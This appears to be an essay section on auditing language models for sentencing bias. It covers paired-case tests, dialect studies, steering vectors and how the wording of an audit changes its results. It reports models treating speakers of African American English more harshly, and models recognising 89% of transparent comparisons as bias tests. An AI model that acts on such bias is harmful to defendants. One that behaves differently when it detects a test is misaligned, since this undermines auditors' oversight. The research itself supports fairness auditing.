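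Posner and Saran doubt that this makes GPT-4o the better judge, because the same reasoning would make students better judges than professionals. They suggest judges may be right to depart from rules that lead to bad outcomes. Their argument is fair for judging in general, but an auditor who tests for legally irrelevant influences has already accepted the law as the standard.

The harder problem is whether sympathy was irrelevant. Posner and Saran note that a judge could take remorse as a sign that the defendant lacked a guilty state of mind. Remorse would plainly be relevant at a sentencing hearing, because it bears on the credit for accepting responsibility. Also, one general was a Croat and the other a Serb, so the experiment changed more than one factor.

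Newer models gave mixed results. The defendant's character did not affect Gemini 3 Pro's decisions but did affect Llama 4 Scout's. In one of two settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to uphold the sympathetic defendant's conviction. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed subtle cues because it read summaries of the longest documents, while the newer models read everything. But they also report that the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the two sides' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

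A second pair of experiments shows why the relevant fact matters. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 federal judges which state's law governed a car accident. The correct answer depended on where the judge was sitting, and one of the two possible laws capped the victim's damages. They also varied whether the driver or the victim was more sympathetic. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, report that the judges followed the law 52% of the time, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed it in every run. Sympathy did not affect the decisions of the judges or the models.

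Sympathy also had no effect on GPT-4.1's decisions, but only half of them followed the law. They were all correct when the rule favoured the state where both people lived and all wrong when it favoured the state where the accident happened. An auditor who varied only sympathy would have passed both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

The 52% figure probably makes the judges look less faithful to the law than they were. Posner and Saran point out that one of the two legal tests leaves room for judgment, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been defensible. Neither experiment involved choosing a sentence.

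### Dialect

The best-known test of models on criminal punishment varied the defendant's dialect without mentioning race. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 versions of five older models, up to GPT-4, a statement by an imaginary defendant as the only evidence. The statement was a tweet in either African American English or standard American English. For example, one might say "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the other "I am so happy".

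The models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of the African American English speakers and 22.8% of the others. Versions of GPT trained on human feedback described African Americans in entirely positive words when asked directly, yet still associated the dialect with negative traits. A test that changed only the stated race would have missed this bias.

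The clearest replication on later models is *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026). It ran the trial task on four small models with public weights, including Saul, a model trained on legal documents. The first of its three tests changed the dialect of the defendant's statement, and the second stated the defendant's race outright.

The third test changed the model's internal state, a method called steering. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and the team compared the lists for texts in the two dialects to find a direction that separates them. They removed any existing signal along that direction, shifted the lists in steps from its "white" end to its "Black" end, and recorded how the conviction rate changed. The table gives the results in percentage points. Positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants.

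| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 |
| Saul 7B | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 |

Cyberey and colleagues found a much weaker dialect effect than Hofmann and colleagues did, and in three of the four models the effect was reversed. Stating the defendant's race made every model more lenient to Black defendants, while steering made every model harsher. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering reveals a dependence on race that ordinary tests don't detect.

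Their evidence is suggestive, but steering has its own problems. When they derived the direction from a different set of texts, Saul's score fell from 19.7 to 4.6. A direction drawn from tweets may capture informality or other features of the writing as well as race, and pushing a model along it may create internal states that no real case file would produce. Outsiders can't steer commercial models unless the company gives them access to the weights.

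Two other 2026 studies, neither about sentencing, found that models still react to dialect. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and aggression. Tweets in African American English got worse ratings, and the gap grew when a model saw the dialect and standard English versions together. Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect made the bias worse. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models tested were more likely to continue such texts in standard English than in the dialect. None of this work repeats the death penalty test on the strongest models of 2026, so the 2024 figures describe models from that time.

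### The list of irrelevant facts

Paired cases remove the need to adjust for relevant facts, but the auditor still has to decide which facts should make no difference. Hu and colleagues list the victim's age as irrelevant in Chinese courts. A US auditor couldn't do the same, because the federal guidelines adjust for some kinds of victim. Basu and Chakraborty class an expert's credentials as irrelevant, though a court may have good reason to trust a better-qualified expert.

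Classifying remorse as legally relevant or irrelevant can change the result of an audit. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports how language models acting as jurors responded to a defendant's remorse. About half didn't respond, a sizable minority became milder, and Grok and a few GPT models became harsher, apparently because they treated regret as an admission of guilt. In an audit of federal sentencing, the models that became milder would be following the law and the unresponsive ones would be ignoring it. An auditor who had listed remorse as irrelevant would instead fault the milder models and pass the unresponsive ones.

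### People who don't exist

Suppose an auditor takes a real file on a white man from a nearly all-white rural county, who has three arrests, and changes only his race, to Black. The new file describes an unusual person, because few Black men live in that county. The three arrests may mean something different if police stop Black men more often. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow called race a "bundle of sticks" in the title of a 2016 article, and an auditor who changes one part of the bundle and leaves the rest alone isn't testing what it is like to be a different race in that court.

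If the auditor changes the name, the neighbourhood and the school together, the case is realistic, but any of them could have caused a difference in the sentence. Hofmann and colleagues tested dialect both on its own and together with the differences in topic that go with it in real life. For the first test they used pairs of translations with the same meaning, and for the second they used unrelated tweets by speakers of each dialect. The results were broadly similar in that experiment.

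Posner and Saran discuss an objection to this method by the researchers George Gui and Olivier Toubia, that a language model fills in whatever a description leaves out. If the auditor changes a name and gives no address, the model may in effect assume a poorer neighbourhood, so two facts have changed. The auditor then can't tell which fact the model responded to. The result is still partly useful in an audit of discrimination, since a court's tool shouldn't make that assumption. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with legal sources, where replacing the authority that governs a case also changes the question the model has to answer.

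### How the auditor asks

The form of the question can affect an audit's result as much as the fact being changed. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested this in hiring, lending and medical triage. They did not test sentencing, so their results don't apply directly to courts, but a sentencing audit would use the same techniques. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using applications that differed in the applicant's name. The models rated applicants one at a time, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four.

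None of the 36 planned comparisons between white and other applicants was significant after correction for the number of tests. The applicant listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to any demographic one. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them as ties. They did the same when only a hobby differed, so a tie is not evidence of fairness to racial groups. When the researchers afterwards asked an open-ended question about the purpose of the request, 89% of the answers described these transparent comparisons as a fairness or bias test. That fell to 2% when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of different quality.

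Vohra and Ravikiran tested what their audit could detect by planting artificial disadvantages in the triage rankings. When they planted a disadvantage of 0.50 of a place, they recovered 0.48. When they planted 0.10, they recovered 0.08, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Any audit that reports no bias in a sentencing tool should include a check like this, because a test too weak to find a planted bias would also miss a real one of the same size.

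Changing the prompt's wording also changed the result in the war crimes experiment. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, the defendant's character began to affect its answers. GPT-4o became more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of the effect in human judges, although Posner and Saran describe the change as bringing the model closer to them. An auditor should therefore use the prompt that a court would use, and repeat the test whenever the prompt changes.

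### Passing every swap

JSIN would pass any test that changed only a defendant's race, because race is not one of its inputs. But the criminal history category is an input, so if earlier courts gave Black defendants longer sentences, JSIN's results would still reflect that difference.

In the invented court, past policing had left twice as many Black defendants as white ones with convictions. A tool that applied the court's rule for white defendants to everyone would never change its answer when the auditor changed the race, yet the systemic gap of 3.6 months would remain. Both copies in a paired case have the same record, so the test treats the record as a fair reason for a longer sentence, which is the assumption behind included-variable bias.

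An auditor can see that gap only by running the tool on real defendants' files and comparing the groups. Real defendants differ in conduct as well as in how police and courts have treated them, so the auditor must again choose which facts to adjust for.
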